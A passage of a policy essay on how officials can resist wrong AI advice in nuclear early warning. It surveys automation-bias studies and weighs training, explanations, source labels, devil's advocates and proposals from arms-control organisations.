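Operators can learn what the software's mistakes look like in a simulator, which can show them ten false alarms in an afternoon. With a reliable classifier, they might otherwise wait ten years to see one. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, an article on treating a life-threatening reaction to infection, recommends that doctors practise with deliberately wrong AI advice. In Tao's launch experiment, participants who had seen one AI failure launched about as rarely as those without AI.

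Professional experience protects reviewers only partly against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

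Practice with false alarms caused by reflected sunlight might not stop an officer from believing test data fed into the live system, or it might make her distrust the software in general. The mix of exercises also matters, because almost every alarm officers meet in service will be false. If most exercises end in a real attack, officers will mostly practise on genuine alarms.

Training takes no time during a warning, so it suits a decision made in minutes better than most other measures. But it helps only those who attend, and a president may have had little preparation.

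### Explaining the recommendation

An explanation gives the reviewer something to test. If the software lists speed and climb as its reasons for classifying an object as a missile, an officer can check both. But *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, reports that explanations can also lead people to accept more recommendations, even when these are incorrect. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

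Medical research has had similar results. The sepsis article cites a randomised study in which a systematically biased model made clinicians less accurate, and explanations did not fully correct this. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiographers and students, used heatmaps as explanations, colouring the parts of an image that influenced the software. The heatmaps tended to make users less sure of their diagnoses, which is useful only when a diagnosis is wrong.

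Language models add a further difficulty because they explain everything fluently, which makes their advice seem more credible (*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, 2026). *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that a fluent rationale may contain unsupported claims, and that the probability a model assigns to its words is not the probability that its conclusion is correct. The extra detail that reduced Israeli personnel's aversion to software may likewise make advice more persuasive even when it is poorly supported.

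When software warns of a missile attack, its explanation is useful if it identifies something an officer can check at once, such as a radar station that should also be detecting the missiles. If the explanation is instead that thousands of signals resemble preparations for war, nobody could check it in ten minutes, and it would mostly make the warning more persuasive.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

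Cognitive forcing measures interrupt automatic acceptance of advice, for example by making people commit to their own judgment before they see the machine's. *AI Watchdog* reports that these measures have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, at least in one-off decisions. But in a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, three forcing measures failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among participants who didn't enjoy effortful thinking.

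The West Point cadets and the players in the drone experiments also gave their own answers before seeing the advice, yet only the cadets usually resisted it when it was wrong. Answering first probably does little to help people resist wrong advice if they are unsure of their answer and can't check it.

Other people may hold too firmly to their first answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* warns that compulsory checks can make someone more attached to a mistaken first view. In the radiography study, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6 per cent among students and 4.3 per cent among qualified radiographers. The radiographers trusted AI less, which protected them here, but the study suggests this may also anchor them to their initial decisions. Aboard the *Vincennes*, writing down "F-14" might have made it even harder for the crew to accept the altitude on their screens.

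A judgment made before seeing the AI's advice is not always independent of the AI. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which people reproduced an AI's biases when they later made judgments without it. An analyst who has used the same classifier for years may reach the same answer as the classifier before seeing its output.

A written first judgment can also be useful to an analyst's superiors, although these experiments did not test this. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent, sees the machine's figure of 70 and moves to 30. If she reports both of her figures, her superiors can treat the 10 per cent as evidence separate from the machine's. Her command could also collect such records to find out how often its staff move towards the machine's figure when it is wrong.

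Officers can record a judgment in seconds, but it is hard to have them do so before they see the software's classification. In a warning centre the software usually raises the alarm, so an officer learns of the event and its classification together. Designers would have to show the sensor readings first and hold back the classification for perhaps 20 seconds. If five people did this in turn, the president would lose more than a minute and a half of decision time. It would be better for several officers to record their judgments at the same time.

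### Showing reviewers the underlying data

An officer with the original sensor readings can notice when they don't support the software's conclusion, as duty officers did in June 1980. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* argues that professional reviewers need evidence they can inspect as well as a rationale they can understand. Similarly, Higgins (2025) argues in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation) that decision-makers in nuclear warning should never rely on AI alone and should always be able to check its conclusions against independent sources.

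However, having the data is not enough. The radiologists had the mammograms in front of them and still followed the wrong suggestions. An officer in a crisis also has a lot to think about, which is when people are most likely to skip independent checks, according to research cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*.

Screens for use in a crisis should show only the few readings that best separate an attack from a false alarm. Selecting those readings could hide something important, but engineers could reduce that risk by fixing the selection in advance, so that the software cannot vary what it shows to suit its conclusion. In a slower crisis, analysts could inspect much more. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which users became better at verifying a data analysis when software broke it into steps and assumptions they could edit.

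Higgins also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. This could catch a mistake that one had learned from bad data. It would not have helped in November 1979, because every algorithm would have received the same simulated attack data.

### Appointing someone to object

If disagreeing is one person's assigned job, a junior officer does not have to risk a career to voice a doubt. The closest experimental support comes from individuals questioning AI advice themselves. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to consider why it might be wrong. This worked better than ordinary explanations, but people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome, so busy officers would be tempted to rush through them.

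There is much less evidence on groups. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a European Leadership Network workshop where military advisers, behavioural scientists and others worked through a simulated nuclear crisis. Participants said that once a group had reached a provisional consensus, objecting to it became socially difficult. They readily accepted AI output that confirmed their existing views and tended to set aside output that contradicted those views. They concluded that procedures should build in room for doubt instead of merely permitting it.

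The workshop also tested automated warnings about bias. Each group played the same crisis three times: first without new technology, then with deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption, and finally with those disruptions plus messages that flagged where bias might enter. Pogrebna and Paul do not report a measured effect for the warnings. The warnings always came in the last round, so any improvement could have come from practice.

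Appointing an official objector can become a formality, since colleagues may discount objections from someone whose job is to object. An objector who has only the machine's summary can challenge its logic but can't offer facts that contradict it. The objector must also challenge reassuring assessments, or the role will push every decision in the same direction and could help a group dismiss a real attack.

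A missile warning leaves no time for debate, but an officer assigned to raise objections could still ask one prepared question, such as "Which sensor should be showing this attack but isn't?" When leaders have days, that officer could do more, such as reading a random sample of the reports that the software left out of the briefing.

### Keeping the source label

A label showing whether a person or a machine produced a claim is useful to a president only if everyone who summarizes the claim or relays it by telephone passes the label on. The closest experimental support for such labels comes from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, in which participants classified tissue samples from imaginary patients with help from a biased, fictitious AI. In three experiments, warnings about the AI's errors reduced the influence of its bias on people's decisions. Participants learned from these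 warnings how the AI could go wrong, which they would not learn from the label "AI-generated".

A good label for a missile warning might read "Software classified this as a launch; nobody has called the radar station," and could also give the software's degree of certainty. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5 per cent of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis, and 40 per cent of the time when its suggestion was wrong. They seemed somewhat more confident with the software's help, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and their confidence did not vary with the software's accuracy. The software's designers now plan to show its degree of certainty beside each suggestion. That will help only if the stated certainty is accurate, which is hard to establish for nuclear attacks.

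Labels fail when people drop them to save space, or when nearly every report carries the same note about AI assistance. They can also lead a sceptical commander to ignore a correct report that an attack is false. In written reports, labels take almost no time to add, because software can attach them automatically and keep them with the claim when others copy it. In a conference call, the procedure would have to require speakers to say where each claim came from and what they had checked themselves.

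### What organisations propose for nuclear forces

Some proposals restrict only what a machine may do. In a July speech published by the Arms Control Association, Daryl Kimball cites a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep command systems using AI under human control and prevent them from starting a nuclear decision on their own. Kimball also wants early-warning algorithms to be physically separated from launch authority. This would stop the software from launching a weapon, but its advice could still persuade a person who has the authority to launch one. *AI and Nuclear Command*, from the Arms Control Association, also starts from launch authority and proposes cooperative security agreements as the source of safeguards.

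Even these limited promises are unsettled. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have fairly easily disavowed machines that launch by themselves, but have not formally committed to renouncing them. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) adds that the lack of a shared understanding of terms such as "human control" is holding back common standards. At this year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States promised a human in the loop for "informing" the president's decisions as well as executing them. That promise covers advice, but does not specify what the human must check.

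The most direct proposal on AI advice comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. In its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams asks all nuclear-armed states to extend their fail-safe reviews to AI. These reviews are independent, periodic examinations of how nuclear and related systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Williams argues that reviewers can no longer assume that systems behave as designed, that engineers can test them adequately or that human judgment remains central. She wants the reviews to cover intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, and doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments.

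A fail-safe review could test whether the people on duty would catch a false warning, though it takes place too long before a crisis to catch a particular one itself. Reviewers could insert wrong AI advice into exercises and count how often officers rejected it, a figure missing from promises of human control.

Higgins's recommendations also concern advice, and he adds that warning systems must still work if the AI fails. Kimball's (2026) proposals in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, an editorial in *Arms Control Today*, include independent audits and regular reports by military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations. Both could cover advice if governments disclosed enough. In his July speech, he goes further and proposes barring AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans or devising new plans during a conflict.

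Other organisations are still developing measures or training the people who would use them. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* project, run with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, calls existing recommendations "tentative and scattershot". It plans to draft specific policies, assess them for the United States, partly through tabletop exercises, and then ask experts whether they would suit other nuclear-armed states. The Institute for Security and Technology discussed its emerging findings on AI in NC3 at Strategic Command's symposium this summer (Cortino, 2026, *IST at STRATCOM*). It also runs a programme for mid-career national security professionals. After a week with its first participants, Murphy writes in *Two Black Boxes* that AI developers and nuclear policymakers urgently need to understand each other's fields. Better understanding should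 help officials question advice, but it does not check any particular warning.

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A government that did not need to launch before warheads landed could give its reviewers hours instead of minutes, which would make almost every other measure easier to use.

### Keeping AI out of nuclear advice

A stricter view is that no procedure makes AI safe enough for this work. The measures above reduce people's reliance on wrong advice without ending it, and many need time or separate evidence, which may not be available after a warning of attack. Nobody can test the software on real nuclear attacks or undo a nuclear war that began by mistake. Kimball quotes Shanahan's judgment that language models are "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for tasks such as intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. Shanahan also says there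 may be no better case for the precautionary principle, the idea that those who want to introduce a dangerous technology should first show that it is safe. He considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis.

People also assess warnings badly without AI. Pogrebna and Paul cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise, as cases where misperception brought nuclear-armed states close to catastrophe. Before their own simulation began, many participants assumed that any conciliatory signal from the adversary would be a trick. Software might correct some human and technical errors. Agahi suggests it could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or recognise that a warning came from a faulty sensor. Faulty equipment has caused several false alarms, so excluding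 AI could mean missing errors it would have caught.

The disagreement depends on how often officers would believe the false alarms that AI adds, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that ten false alarms a decade reach senior officers, who wrongly believe 1 per cent of them, which makes one serious error per century. AI then removes eight of the ten alarms but adds one that is much more convincing. If officers believe 20 per cent of the new alarms, serious errors rise to 2.2 per century. If better review cuts that share to 5 per cent, serious errors fall to 0.7 per century. In this example, AI improves safety only if officers believe fewer than 8 per cent of the new alarms. Supporters of excluding AI can fairly answer that nobody knows the real rate and that it would be dangerous to discover it during a crisis.

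Exclusion would also be difficult to enforce, because AI can influence commanders through conventional systems. Shanahan (2026) stressed this danger again in September, in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*. A ban that covered only NC3 would not have stopped the report on the Chinese ship.

A narrower ban could cover only AI output that people can't check in the time they have. It might allow software that reports a faulty sensor, because technicians can test the sensor, but forbid software that ranks nuclear strikes or predicts an adversary's intentions. To enforce this ban, a government would still need reliable labels showing which reports to its leaders contain an AI's conclusions.
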